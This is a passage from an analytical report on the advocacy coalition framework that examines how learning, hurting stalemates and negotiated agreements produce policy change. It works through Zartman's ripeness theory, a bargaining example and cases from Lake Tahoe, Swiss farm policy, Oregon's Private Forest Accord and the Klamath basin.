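Voluntary forums may attract people who are already willing to learn. In Colorado, people who preferred collaboration to other ways of making decisions also reported more learning. This preference and gender accounted for about 16% of the variation in learning, and adding the features of the forum and its leadership raised that to only about 20%. Koebele treats the preference as something people brought with them, but she measured it in 2016, after the process had been running for a decade. Some respondents may have come to prefer collaboration because they had learned from it.

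The forums plausibly attracted moderates, but these studies don't establish it. People who like collaboration don't necessarily hold moderate policy beliefs, since someone with uncompromising views on river protection can still prefer a roundtable to a lawsuit. Koebele also reports that many people joined to defend their own interests, and nearly half the members of the hostile Washington committee changed an opinion. Survey response was a further filter, because people who thought the process was a waste of time had little reason to answer, and two-thirds of the Colorado members did not respond.

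The larger weakness is the lack of comparison groups. These researchers mostly surveyed people inside forums and did not follow similar people outside them, who may also have changed their minds over the same years. A finding that 55% of participants changed an opinion therefore doesn't show how many would have done so without the forum. Research on Lake Tahoe is a partial exception because it compares an adversarial period with a later collaborative one.

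### Did changed beliefs change policy?

Koebele's data supported her fourth hypothesis. People who reported more learning also reported more policy change, and adding learning to her other variables explained about 22 percentage points more of the variation in their policy change ratings. But she measured policy change by asking respondents whether they thought the process had improved water planning, produced new solutions, brought in new perspectives and so on. They rated their learning in the same survey, so anyone who had enjoyed the process might have rated both highly. Koebele considers this halo effect and doubts that it explains the result, but agrees that researchers need more objective measures of policy change.

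Outsiders could observe some change. One interviewee said that "multi-purpose projects" used to mean projects for farms and cities, and now clearly included the environment. Colorado also got its first statewide water plan. But the process followed a drought and the plan followed a governor's order, so neither is good evidence that learning alone can change policy. According to Koebele, the 2014 restatement of the framework predicts that learning will produce only minor changes unless it coincides with an external or internal shock.

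In Denmark, the shift in core beliefs made major change less likely. As people turned against market reform, a solution that left most pharmacy regulation in place gained legitimacy. Denmark deregulated some medicine distribution in October 2001 but did not adopt the full liberalisation that one coalition had wanted. Learning between coalitions can therefore protect existing policy, particularly if the details of a reform look worse than the general idea.

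The forest study suggests that policy can also change beliefs. The 1994 plan was a major policy change, moving the main goal of federal forest management in the region from timber to biodiversity. The belief changes Lange recorded came afterwards, and many of the people she interviewed attributed theirs to seeing the policy carried out.

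## How does a stalemate produce a negotiated agreement?

Opposing coalitions can settle a dispute without changing each other's minds. A farmers' coalition might accept a deal that leaves more water in California's rivers because it expects to do worse in court, even if it still believes that the rivers exist to supply farms. Its decision depends on what it can expect to get without a settlement, which Roger Fisher and William Ury named the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" in *Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation handbook. A hurting stalemate makes that alternative worse for both sides at once.

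### The theory of ripeness

The term "hurting stalemate" comes from the political scientist I. William Zartman, who studies how wars end. *Ripeness* (Zartman 2000) distinguishes two approaches to negotiation. One, which he associates with Fisher and Ury among others, focuses on finding the right proposal. His own focuses on finding the right time, because warring parties often ignore a workable proposal for years and then accept it once they have run out of other options. Sabatier and Weible's nine conditions draw on both approaches. Some concern the parties' alternatives to a deal, and the rest concern how to run the talks.

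Zartman calls a conflict "ripe" when both sides perceive a hurting stalemate and a way out. In the stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful for both, though not necessarily to the same degree or for the same reasons. The two sides see a way out when they think that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one, even if they have no particular solution in mind. According to Zartman, ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin, but somebody still has to start them, and they may fail.

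Whether a stalemate produces an agreement depends on what the parties believe about their situation. In November 1989 the FMLN, the rebel movement in El Salvador's civil war, launched its largest offensive. Its fighters entered the capital but could not dislodge the government or start a popular uprising. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later wrote that the rebels learned from the offensive that they could not win by revolt, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. The FMLN had been reconsidering its prospects since 1988, so the deadlock probably began before the offensive made both sides recognise it.

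An event like that offensive looks a lot like an internal shock. Zartman thinks a recent or approaching catastrophe helps, because it shows the parties how much worse things could get, but he doesn't think it is necessary. His main example is South Africa, where the government and its opponents negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because of the disaster they expected rather than the casualties they had already suffered. Still, he thinks parties are more likely to recognise a stalemate late in a conflict, after they have tried everything else. He also knows of few studies of early settlements.

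In the advocacy coalition framework, coalitions escalate a dispute by filing a lawsuit, lobbying the legislature or putting a measure on the ballot. They reach a stalemate when none of these venues looks promising. Sabatier and Weible's list of conditions for a negotiated agreement doesn't include a way out as a separate condition, although a neutral leader and a dispute that is partly about facts would both make one easier to find.

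### A numerical example

Suppose two coalitions contest a prize worth 100, and each gives up 20 to fight, whatever the outcome. A coalition that puts its probability of winning at p expects to gain 100p − 20 by fighting, so it will reject any settlement worth less.

If each coalition expects to win with probability 0.8, each expects to gain 100 × 0.8 − 20 = 60 and demands at least that much. The two demands add up to 120, but there is only 100 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both. Their true chances of winning can't add up to 1.6, so at least one coalition must be too optimistic, but each can assume the other is the one that is wrong.

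Now suppose years of deadlock lower both estimates to 0.5. Each coalition expects to gain only 100 × 0.5 − 20 = 30 by fighting on, so each will accept 30 or more. Any split that gives each side between 30 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as they expected to be by fighting. This range is 40 wide, which is the total the two sides would have spent on fighting.

A deal is possible even if both coalitions remain somewhat overoptimistic, as long as their estimated chances of winning add up to 1.4 or less. If each still believes it has a 0.7 chance, each demands 50 and an even split is just possible. Higher costs can have the same effect. If both estimates stay at 0.8 but the cost of fighting rises from 20 to 30, each side again demands 50. A painful stalemate can therefore make a deal possible by lowering each side's estimate of its chance of winning and by raising the cost of fighting.

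A better settlement can also make agreement possible. Suppose the two coalitions could store floodwater underground only by cooperating, and that doing so made a settlement worth 130 in total. Each could then receive the 60 it originally demanded, with 10 left over, even though both remained overconfident. Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, describes the stalemate as a push towards negotiation and the way out as a pull. During the talks, the parties have to turn a vague way out into what he calls a mutually enticing opportunity.

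The calculation changes when one coalition already has what it wants. Suppose the farmers' coalition holds all 100 and the environmental coalition has a 0.1 chance of taking it. Fighting would be worth 100 × 0.1 − 20 = −10 to that coalition, so it doesn't fight. The farmers keep 100 by doing nothing and have no reason to settle, however unhappy their opponents are.

The environmental groups' threat to fight becomes credible only if their chance of winning rises above 0.2. At 0.3, a fight would be worth 10 to them and, if the farmers agree about the odds, 50 to the farmers. The farmers would then do better to give up between 10 and 50 than to fight. A weak coalition therefore needs a credible way to hurt the strong one before it can expect a serious offer.

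This simple model assumes that the coalitions can divide the prize, will keep their promises, and care only about the average result. Real parties often behave less sensibly. Zartman cites research suggesting that people who have already invested heavily in a conflict tend to keep escalating, which is one way they end up in damaging deadlocks. He also describes ripeness as a change in the game the parties think they are playing. At first, each prefers to fight whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Later, continued fighting by both looks worse than giving in, as in the game of chicken. The danger in chicken is that each side may wait for the other to give in.

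### The nine conditions

Sabatier and Weible's conditions concern both whether coalitions will negotiate and whether they can reach an agreement that lasts:

- A hurting stalemate: a coalition that is content with the status quo can join the talks simply to delay change.
- Inclusion: all the major parties should take part. A group that the others leave out has no stake in the deal and may attack it in court or in the legislature.
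- Neutral leadership: people distrust proposals that come from opponents. A chair whom both sides consider neutral can make the same proposal without either side appearing to give in.
- A consensus rule: a coalition takes a large risk by joining if the other members can outvote it on something fundamental. A veto makes it safer to join, and it forces the others to deal with that coalition's objections.
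- Mixed funding: as in a professional forum, neither side should have reason to suspect the other of buying the result.
- Time and commitment: the same people should meet repeatedly, probably for a year or more. A new representative doesn't know why the others made their earlier concessions and may reopen them.
- A partly empirical dispute: the coalitions can study how much water salmon need and adjust a deal to the answer. A purely moral conflict, such as one over abortion, gives them little to investigate, and each side may think it wrong to compromise.
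- Trust: the parts of a deal often come due at different times. Farmers who reduce pumping this spring in return for support for a reservoir in five years have to believe that the support will come.
- Poor alternative venues: a coalition that expects a friendlier judge or legislature next year will wait.

The nine conditions overlap. The definition of a hurting stalemate already includes the lack of a better venue, so the first and last conditions are largely the same. Several of the others repeat the advice on designing professional forums. Trust can also result from good talks, and opponents who already trusted each other might not have reached a stalemate. Counting how many of the nine conditions a case meets would therefore be a poor way to predict an agreement.

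The effect of the consensus rule also depends heavily on the stalemate. A veto encourages members to find terms they can all accept when everyone needs a deal, but it lets a coalition that is comfortable with the status quo block change without losing anything. In the last case above, a consensus rule would let the farmers keep all of their 100.

Including everyone has a drawback too, because each new party brings another set of demands and, under a consensus rule, another veto. *Collaborative public management and democracy* (Leach, 2006) assessed a random sample of 76 watershed partnerships (groups that meet to manage a river basin) in California and Washington State and found that some were exclusionary. Leaving out the most difficult opponents may make an agreement easier to reach but harder to carry out.

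Negotiators also have to be able to speak for their side. Zartman originally counted valid spokesmen as a third element of ripeness. He later removed them from the definition, but he still considers it necessary that each side have a leader who can deliver its compliance. This is hard for an advocacy coalition, which may consist of dozens of organisations with no common leader. An irrigation district that signs a water agreement, for example, can't stop a southern city in the same coalition from suing.

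Members of a coalition may also tire of a conflict at different times. In a study that Zartman discusses, Stephen Stedman found that only some of the parties to the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe needed to perceive a hurting stalemate, and that a change of leader could make a party recognise one when nothing else had changed. Görzig and Hofmann (2016) argue in *The Hurting Way Out* that if one side receives a generous way out, its factions won't all reach the stalemate at the same time. Presumably the moderates accept while the others fight on, so the agreement covers only part of the coalition.

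### Where trust comes from

*To Trust an Adversary* (Leach and Sabatier, 2005) compares two explanations of how trust develops among policy elites who negotiate face to face over a long period in partnerships that seek consensus. Rational-choice theory holds that people trust those who have delivered results, while social psychology holds that they respond more to how others treat them. The psychological hypotheses did as well or better overall. Whether participants considered the process legitimate and fair explained their trust in one another better than the partnership's record of producing policies they could all accept.

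Trust was higher in small, stable groups with clear decision rules, and among people who were generally trusting or shared policy beliefs. It was lower where participants showed the devil shift, which Leach and Sabatier define here as believing that one's opponents have more power than one's allies. Political stalemate also predicted higher trust, which is encouraging for the theory because a stalemate could easily have left people too bitter to trust anyone. Belonging to more voluntary associations did not predict higher trust, and in some results it predicted less.

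These findings support several of the nine conditions, but only for people who were already negotiating, so they don't show how often a stalemate leads opponents to negotiate. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because someone who has come to trust the other members will probably rate the process as fairer. Trust and agreement are also different outcomes, so a related chapter, *Are trust and social capital the keys to success?* (2005), relates trust within 76 watershed partnerships in the two states to how much they agreed on, which projects they carried out and how satisfied their members were.

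### Is ripeness visible only afterwards?

Several critics of Zartman, including Marieke Kleiboer and Roy Licklider, have objected that his theory is circular because researchers can judge whether a moment was ripe only by whether talks succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness before negotiations begin. Leaders may say that they can't win or can't bear the conflict much longer, and that they could make a deal with the other side. Casualty figures and other evidence of harm can support these statements. In a policy dispute, a researcher might look for a coalition that tells its own members that neither the courts nor the legislature will give them what they want.

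This answers the charge of circularity in principle, but the theory is harder to apply, and even experienced diplomats can disagree about whether a conflict is ripe. In June 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and concluded that the parties did not yet feel enough danger to negotiate seriously. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the war in Bosnia, called this a crucial misreading. Chester Crocker, who spent years mediating between Angola and South Africa, identified specific signs of ripeness in that conflict but also called correct timing a matter of "feel and instinct".

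Zartman accepts that his theory can't predict when a ripe moment will come, only what has to be present for talks to begin productively. Even this claim is hard to disprove, because he excludes insincere talks, such as those held to gain time or satisfy an ally. A critic who found talks without a hurting stalemate would also have to prove that the parties were sincere. A fair test would rate the ripeness of many conflicts in advance and follow all of them, including the ripe ones in which nobody negotiated. Most of the evidence comes from cases that researchers chose because something had happened, as it does for the framework's four routes to policy change.

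### When pain hardens a side

Zartman gives several reasons why pain sometimes makes people fight harder. Most people who meet opposition try again before they consider giving up. Pressure also worsens their opinion of their opponent, which justifies further resistance. This resembles the devil shift. Some believers take suffering as evidence that their cause is worth it. During the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, which Zartman also discusses, the United States expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iran would not negotiate while it thought the United States was exerting pressure rather than admitting fault.

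In the numerical example, this acts as a reward for fighting. Suppose deadlock has lowered both estimates to 0.5, but holding out brings each coalition 20 in donations or prestige. The reward offsets what each side loses by fighting, so each demands 50 and only an even split is possible. Any larger reward rules out a deal. Advocacy groups may well be in this position, because a visible enemy helps them raise money and recruit members. The leaders who decide whether to settle may also gain from the fight while farmers or fishing crews bear the losses.

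Zartman replies that some resistance is normal, and that his theory applies only after the parties have tried and failed to break out of the deadlock. He argues that committed believers take longer to negotiate but eventually do, because they "must eat too". This argument is weaker for policy disputes, where advocates rarely face such hardship and a well-funded group can live with a stalemate for decades. The reply also makes the theory harder to refute, since anyone can explain a failure to negotiate by saying that the parties haven't suffered enough yet.

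Zartman himself is more troubled by the theory's dependence on conflict. If people negotiate only when they are stuck and in pain, there is little hope of settling a dispute early, and a mediator may have to make the conflict worse to end it. He would like attractive opportunities to bring people to negotiate as well, but has found few examples. He also expects agreements that rest on pain alone to be unstable. One of his examples is the 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed. The ceasefire stopped the main fighting without a political settlement, and in 2020 the two countries returned to full-scale war.

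### The dispute over negotiated rulemaking

American federal agencies have tried negotiation as a regular way to write regulations. Normally an agency proposes a regulation, invites public comments and then issues the final rule. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first convenes a committee of companies, citizen groups and other affected parties to draft the proposal with agency staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, the members try to reach consensus by weighing their priorities and making tradeoffs. Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990, and supporters promised that it would produce rules faster and lead to fewer lawsuits.

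Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found little sign of either. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings and completed 35, out of more than 47,000 final rules since 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed twelve, more than any other agency, in an average of 1,013 days. The average was 1,108 days for a group of the agency's more substantial rules that other researchers had studied. This saving of about three months is doubtful, because Coglianese started counting when the agency announced its intention to negotiate. For four of the twelve rules, the average in the agency's internal files was about four months longer than his.

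The results on litigation were worse. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules (50%) in court, compared with about 26% of all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991 and 35% of significant rules under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991. Supporters had claimed that negotiation reduced the rate of legal challenges from 80% to 20%, but Coglianese found no systematic analysis behind the 80% figure.

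Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would happen by luck about one time in five. If negotiation had reduced that chance to 20%, six or more would happen only about 2% of the time. The numbers are therefore much stronger evidence that negotiation did not reduce challenges as promised than that it increased them.

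Some of the lawsuits came from groups outside the talks. In 1991 environmental groups and the owners of an Arizona power station agreed on limits to the pollution that was spoiling the view at the Grand Canyon. The agreement was widely praised, although the EPA had not used the formal procedure. Five irrigation and water districts that bought the station's electricity then sued because they expected to pay more for it. A committee on cleaner petrol had no representative from the tank-truck companies, and their trade association challenged the resulting rule because it made them liable for the fuel they carried. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association that had been on the same committee, also sued, within ten days of the final rule.

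Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, called Coglianese's findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He argued that relying on official notices made negotiations look longer than they were, because agencies had sometimes published a proposal well before deciding to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had not used those earlier notices. Harter also objected that one rule was late because Congress had changed the law in the meantime. Coglianese acknowledged this, but pointed out that new legislation delays ordinary rules too.

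In a second critique in 2000, Harter argued that Coglianese had treated very different kinds of lawsuit alike. The petrol cases partly support this objection. The Petroleum Institute sued over a provision on the confidentiality of company data, which the EPA revised to settle the case. A company sued over an inconsistency that the agency acknowledged and corrected. Such disputes take time, but they leave most of a rule in place. But they are still lawsuits, and preventing lawsuits was one of the main arguments for the procedure. Coglianese rejected the second critique as well.

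In a study by Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein, which Coglianese discusses, 85% of participants in negotiated rulemakings reported that the benefits at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% of participants in ordinary rulemakings. The difference was not statistically significant. Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation can create new conflicts, such as disputes over who belongs on the committee or whether the final rule matches what its members agreed.

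The dispute is only a partial test of Sabatier and Weible's theory. These committees met several of the nine conditions, including a consensus rule and usually a broad membership, but an agency could convene one without a hurting stalemate. If the talks failed, the agency could write the rule in the ordinary way, and anyone who disliked the result could still go to court. The committees also mostly filled in the details of laws Congress had already passed, so even successful ones usually produced only minor policy change.

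## Which major policy changes came without a shock?

The largest published count of the framework's applications includes at most ten major policy changes for which researchers found no external shock. Individual cases also tend to look less clear-cut when examined closely. Three negotiated settlements dealt with building at Lake Tahoe, Swiss farm payments and Oregon's private forests. Of these, Oregon's comes closest to a major change that opponents agreed to without a shock, and it could still lapse at the end of 2027.

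### How often researchers find each route

Pierce, Peterson and Hicks (2020), in *Policy Change*, reviewed 67 journal articles from 2007 to 2014 that used the framework to explain policy change. The articles covered 148 policy processes. Policy changed in 131 of them and stayed the same in 17. Detailed study notes on the review, Knowt's *Policy Change*, give the number of cases in which researchers identified each route:

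| Route | Present, of 131 changes | The only route found | Present, of 17 cases without change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External shock | 78 (60%) | 20 | 10 (59%) |
| Policy-oriented learning | 73 (56%) | 16 | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 13 | 2 (12%) |
| Order from a higher authority | 20 (15%) | 2 | 0 |
| Internal shock | 13 (10%) | 1 | 1 (6%) |

More than half of the changes (71) combined two or more routes, and 52 had only one. The researchers identified no route in the other eight. A major change among those eight would refute the framework's revised hypothesis if it really had no route, but the researchers may not have looked for every route.

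Change without a recorded shock is fairly common in this literature. Learning alone or negotiation alone accounts for 29 of the changes (22%). Including combinations, the figures imply that about 40 changes had at least one identified route but no shock of either kind. At most five of these involved an order from a higher authority.

Major changes without an external shock are harder to find, mainly because researchers often don't say whether the change they studied was major. They called 28 of the 131 changes major and 20 minor, and left the other 83 unlabelled. External shocks were present in 18 of the 28 major changes. Some of the other ten may have involved an internal shock or an order from a higher authority.

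The last column of the table fits poorly with the original theory, because external shocks were just as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed. Negotiated agreements were more common where policy changed, but with only 17 cases, the difference is weak evidence. Researchers may also miss talks that collapsed, because they usually identify negotiation by a signed deal.

The review gives only weak support to the idea that a hurting stalemate comes before a deal. Researchers identified a stalemate in 12 of the 41 negotiated changes, and a policy broker in 12. They found neither in any of the 17 cases without change. Mobilisation by the weaker coalition was much more common. It occurred in 31 of the 41 negotiated changes, compared with 50 of the other 90 changes. This fits the bargaining logic, in which a dominant coalition has no reason to settle until its opponents can threaten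 it.

In at least half of the 73 policy changes that involved learning, researchers did not report a change in either coalition's beliefs. They reported a change in the dominant coalition's beliefs in 24 cases and in the minority coalition's beliefs in 12. In the remaining cases, the learning may have been about strategy, or about details that the researchers did not treat as beliefs.

Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues instead followed one subsystem over time in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*. They identified 76 changes in Colorado's oil and gas policy between 2007 and 2021, and used government documents, news articles, social media and interviews to find what had preceded each. All four routes were relevant, but they also found changes that grew out of earlier policy decisions, attempts to reduce conflict, and what they call technocratic learning. They conclude that the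 four routes are an incomplete explanation. Their results also make it harder to say what counts as a change without a shock. If a shock leads to one new rule, and that rule creates a problem that leads to three more, it isn't obvious whether to attribute the later rules to the shock.

### Why the counts are uncertain

The review has the usual bias towards studying change. Policy changed in 89% of the processes it covers, although most policies stay the same in most years. It also includes only English-language journals, and 54 of the 131 changes concern environment or energy.

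Classifying the cases took considerable judgment. *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Pierce's conference paper on the same 67 articles, reports that pairs of coders agreed at least 80% of the time on every item. But two coders will often agree by chance when a feature is rare. For Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the paper reports only that values exceeded 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Pierce calls that moderate. The coders also worked from what other researchers had written, so any disagreement among those researchers about what counts as a shock carried over into the coding.

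Almost any long case history contains a shock. Suppose that recessions, disasters and changes of government large enough to affect a subsystem occur at random, once every four years on average. The probability of a decade without any would be e^(−10/4), or about 8%, so someone who looked hard enough would find an external shock in about 92% of ten-year histories, whether or not it had any effect. The review's figure of 60% suggests that researchers mostly record the shocks they think mattered, or that many of them study shorter periods. Either way, the figure depends on their judgment about causes.

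The routes also overlap. Researchers found an external shock in 46 of the 73 changes that involved learning, and in 18 of the 41 that involved negotiation. This may be partly because shocks make people learn. Nohrstedt, in *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, argues that after a disruption, officials and others often work out what to do as they go along, in temporary groups that discuss, try things and adjust. Most accounts instead assume that coalitions use the crisis to push plans they already had. If Nohrstedt is right, some cases of learning are the later stages of a response to a shock. The review can't separate these from other cases of learning, because many of the studies don't record the order of events.

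Finally, outside conditions can change slowly, without a shock. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019), in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, followed German energy policy from 1983 to 2013. The coalition for renewable energy grew larger and more varied, while the coalitions for fossil fuels and nuclear power weakened. Much of this resulted from earlier policy. Government support helped wind and solar power spread, which gave more firms and workers a stake in them and changed what people thought the technologies could do. The larger coalition could then press for further support.

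Schmid and his co-authors object to treating such developments as external. Truly external events, such as earthquakes, are at one end of a scale, and the results of the subsystem's own policies are at the other. A researcher who looks only for sudden events will classify a slow shift in costs or jobs as "no shock" and may overstate the role of learning or negotiation in what followed. Still, a coalition can start such a slow shift on purpose, which it can hardly do with a recession or a disaster.

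### Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, is known for its clear water. From the 1960s, building around the lake washed more sediment and nutrients into it, which clouded the water and fed algae. Environmental groups and California officials wanted strict limits on building, while property owners, developers and many local officials wanted far looser ones. Sabatier and his co-authors first measured the devil shift among the people in this dispute.

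In 1980 California, Nevada and Congress rewrote the compact that created the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency, which controls building around the lake. The new compact required the agency to set environmental standards and write a plan to meet them. The agency adopted a plan in April 1984, and California sued the same day because it considered the plan too weak. A federal court blocked the plan with an injunction that lasted until the agency adopted a new plan in 1987.

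The injunction hurt both sides. Owners of vacant lots could not build, and some were suing for compensation. The environmental groups had stopped the plan they disliked, but they had no better plan and could not be sure the courts would keep helping them. The agency brought the opponents together with an outside facilitator for a long series of workshops. Under the resulting plan, the agency scored each vacant lot by how much damage building there would do. Owners could build on the less sensitive lots, within a yearly limit on new houses.

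Tahoe had no disaster, and it met several of Sabatier and Weible's nine conditions: a stalemate both sides disliked, neutral leadership, repeated meetings, and a dispute partly about facts, since soil scientists can test which slopes erode. But Tahoe is weaker evidence for major change by negotiation than it first appears, because the states and Congress had already changed the policy core in 1980, when they put environmental standards first. The negotiators settled how to carry out that decision, and a federal court created the deadlock that made them negotiate.

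Weible and Sabatier (2009), in *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, used Tahoe to test two assumptions behind collaborative policymaking: that collaboration reduces conflict to an intermediate level, and that joint fact-finding helps people combine science with their values. They compared surveys of people involved in Tahoe policy from the early 1980s, when policymaking was adversarial, and from around 2000, when it was collaborative. The coalitions' beliefs were closer together in the later period.

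But the later survey came more than ten years after the agreement, so it can't show whether beliefs converged before the agreement or because of it. Turnover among participants may also explain part of the convergence.

The settlement lasted, and the 1987 plan remained the basis of policy until the agency replaced it in 2012. Nevada passed a law in 2011 threatening to leave the compact, but repealed the threat in 2013. The lake's water, however, is still much cloudier than in the late 1960s.

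### Swiss farm payments

Switzerland supports its farmers generously, mostly through direct payments. A reform that took effect in 2014 tied each type of payment to a public goal, such as biodiversity or an attractive landscape, and ended the general payments for keeping livestock. In *Policy Change Through Negotiated Agreements*, Metz, Lieberherr and colleagues (2020) call the extent of the change surprising and attribute it to a negotiated agreement rather than a disaster or a change of government.

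Metz and her co-authors grouped the organisations involved by their beliefs and mapped the connections between them. Organisations from different coalitions came together because they agreed on secondary beliefs, such as which kinds of payment to use, and the agreement was not based on coalitions with shared policy core beliefs. For example, a conservation group and a farmers' group could both support payments for flower-rich meadows, one for the insects and the other for the income. Both green and conservative groups conceded some points and won others, which the researchers call partial success.

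The two sides may have initially held fairly similar views on the policy instruments. *Greening agriculture in the agricultural policy process*, which analysed this reform and an earlier one, found that the organisations involved were willing to use targeted payments to strengthen environmental services.

The Swiss case doesn't fit Sabatier and Weible's account of stalemate, in which everyone finds the deadlock unbearable. In an earlier version of their paper, Metz and colleagues reported that a conservative coalition strongly supported the status quo. They suggest that Switzerland's regular cycle of farm reform partly explains why there was a deal anyway, and that the framework may need a different definition of negotiated agreement.

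The cycle could work by removing the option of doing nothing. Parliament sets the farm budget for about four years at a time, so a new proposal comes up even if nobody urgently wants one. A coalition that likes the current system can't count on keeping it by staying out of the talks. A built-in deadline may therefore have some of the same effect as a hurting stalemate, with less damage. Swiss coalitions also have a reason to seek broad agreement, since opponents of a new law can collect signatures to force a national vote on it.

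The 2014 Swiss agricultural reform is a doubtful case of major change. The Swiss Federal Office for Agriculture's *Adopted agricultural policy reforms* (2025) calls the replacement of price supports by direct payments, which it dates to 2002, the "most significant change". It says the 2014 reform aligned those payments more closely with goals already in the constitution. On that reading, the basic direction of policy had changed earlier, and the 2014 reform was a large change in the instruments. A deal that rests on secondary beliefs would probably change instruments first.

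The reform has survived, but it didn't lead to the greener farm policy some supporters wanted. According to *Why is agricultural policy not more environmentally ambitious?* (Mann and Kaiser, 2023), Switzerland keeps missing its environmental targets for farming, and three later attempts to transform the policy failed. Voters also rejected two initiatives against pesticides in June 2021, each by about 61% to 39%. Parliament has since adopted smaller changes.

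### Oregon's Private Forest Accord

No published study appears to have applied the framework to Oregon's accord. Calling the accord a negotiated agreement in Sabatier and Weible's sense is therefore this report's interpretation, based on news reports, official documents and the parties' own accounts.

Timber companies and environmental groups had fought for years over logging on about 10 million acres of private forest in Oregon. The Wild Salmon Center, a conservation group that signed the Private Forest Accord, describes the old rules as far behind those of other West Coast states (*Oregon's Private Forest Accord*, 2024). Several forestry bills stalled in the legislature in 2019, according to Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that also signed the accord (*Landmark Agreement in Oregon Heralds a New Era of Cooperation and Progress*).

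Both sides then prepared ballot measures. *Deal sets course for overhaul of private forest management in Oregon* (Parks, 2021) reported that the environmental groups' measures included strict limits on spraying pesticides from the air and more protection for forest waters. The industry wanted the state to compensate landowners when regulations limited their logging. Governor Kate Brown pressed the two sides to negotiate instead.

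The two sides moved quickly after that, according to the Oregon Forest Resources Institute's timeline. On February 10, 2020, they signed a memorandum agreeing to withdraw their forestry measures and related lawsuits. In June the legislature passed a first bill that both had recommended, which widened no-spray zones around homes and schools. Mediated talks began in January 2021, with six representatives from each side, and produced a deal on October 30. The legislature wrote the deal into law in March 2022.

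The timber companies' stated reasons fit the theory well. Grady Mulbery, chief executive of the timber company Roseburg, said the accord reduced the risk of "unscientific ballot measures and never-ending bills" (quoted in Timber Harvesting's *Oregon Timber Agreement Said To Be Historic*). In *The Oregon Private Forest Accords, Part 2*, Kerr imagined a timber executive reasoning that the industry could outspend the environmental groups on a ballot campaign but might still lose, because polls showed how much Oregonians cared about water. Kerr is a conservationist and had no access to the industry's discussions, so this is an informed guess. If he is right, the environmental groups had the credible threat that a weaker coalition needs.

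There was no obvious shock before the two sides agreed to negotiate. The memorandum came about a month before the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of Oregon. Wildfires burned roughly a million acres there in September 2020, after the first joint bill but before the mediated talks. The fires may have affected the terms, but they can't explain why the talks were arranged. The ballot measures were a deliberate strategy, not a disaster or a change of government.

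Slower outside changes probably did matter. The federal government had protected Oregon's coho salmon under the Endangered Species Act since the 1990s, so landowners could face legal trouble if logging harmed the fish. This gave the industry a reason to make a deal. If the state could get a federal permit for its forestry rules, landowners who followed them would be legally protected when ordinary logging unintentionally harmed a protected species.

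The new rules widened the buffers of uncut trees along streams by 10% to 100%, depending on the stream's type and location, and protected some streams without fish for the first time. They also required landowners to leave trees on unstable slopes and to repair or redesign roads that washed sediment into the water. The state offered small landowners a tax credit for timber they could no longer cut. A committee of interested parties, with an independent science team, now advises the state on future changes to the rules.

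On balance, this looks like a major change in what the rules are for, although a strict reader of the framework could argue that the policy core stayed the same. The state now has to show that its forestry rules protect the habitat of fish and amphibians, and it has a standing procedure for revising them as evidence comes in. But the same state law still governs private logging, and wider buffers could count as a change of detail. The planned federal permit also doesn't cover pesticides, one of the main issues in the ballot fight.

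Most of the nine conditions were present. Neither side could be sure of winning in the legislature or at the ballot box. The governor and mediators provided leadership from outside the two camps, and the talks ran for ten months under a consensus rule. Thirteen conservation groups and about a dozen timber companies and associations signed. The main exception was funding, because the state helped pay for the talks and the sides did not have to fund them jointly.

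The parties also faced a problem of trust, because landowners had to accept the stricter rules years before they could get the permit. The Oregon Legislature (2022) therefore kept the new policies in effect only if the federal government issued a permit by December 31, 2027. This condition made it safer for the industry to sign and gives the environmental groups a strong reason to help the state get the permit.

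Nobody can yet say whether Oregon's Private Forest Accord will last. The state has done its part so far. The Oregon Department of Forestry's *PFA Habitat Conservation Plan* (2026) lists more than 100 rule changes, and its *Private Forest Accord Habitat Conservation Plan* (2026) shows almost every legal duty as complete or on schedule. The department submitted its latest draft of the conservation plan in December 2025. *Biological Goals and Objectives & Effectiveness Monitoring* (Weikel, 2026), a presentation by the official who coordinates the plan, gave December 2027 as the target for the permit, the same month as the legal deadline. The agencies still had to publish drafts, take public comments and complete an environmental review.

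Funding is another weak point. The legislature has paid for the research programme with one-time grants, including about $3 million for research projects in 2023 and $3.1 million in 2025. The department expects the research on roads alone to cost $5.4 million.

### The Klamath water agreement

A deal can meet most of the nine conditions and still fail because someone outside it can veto it. The Klamath River flows from southern Oregon to the coast of northern California, and farmers, Native American tribes and fishing communities had fought over its water for decades. In the drought of 2001, the federal government cut off irrigation water to most of the farms in its Klamath Project to protect endangered fish. The next year it restored deliveries and tens of thousands of salmon died in the lower river, so by then each side had seen how badly it could lose.

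More than forty parties signed the Klamath Basin Restoration Agreement in February 2010, including farmers' organisations, three tribes, fishing groups and the governments of Oregon and California. Farmers accepted limits on the water they took in return for more certain deliveries, and the tribes agreed not to use some of their water rights against the farms. The agreement also provided for hundreds of millions of dollars of river restoration, and a companion agreement for the removal of four hydroelectric dams that blocked salmon.

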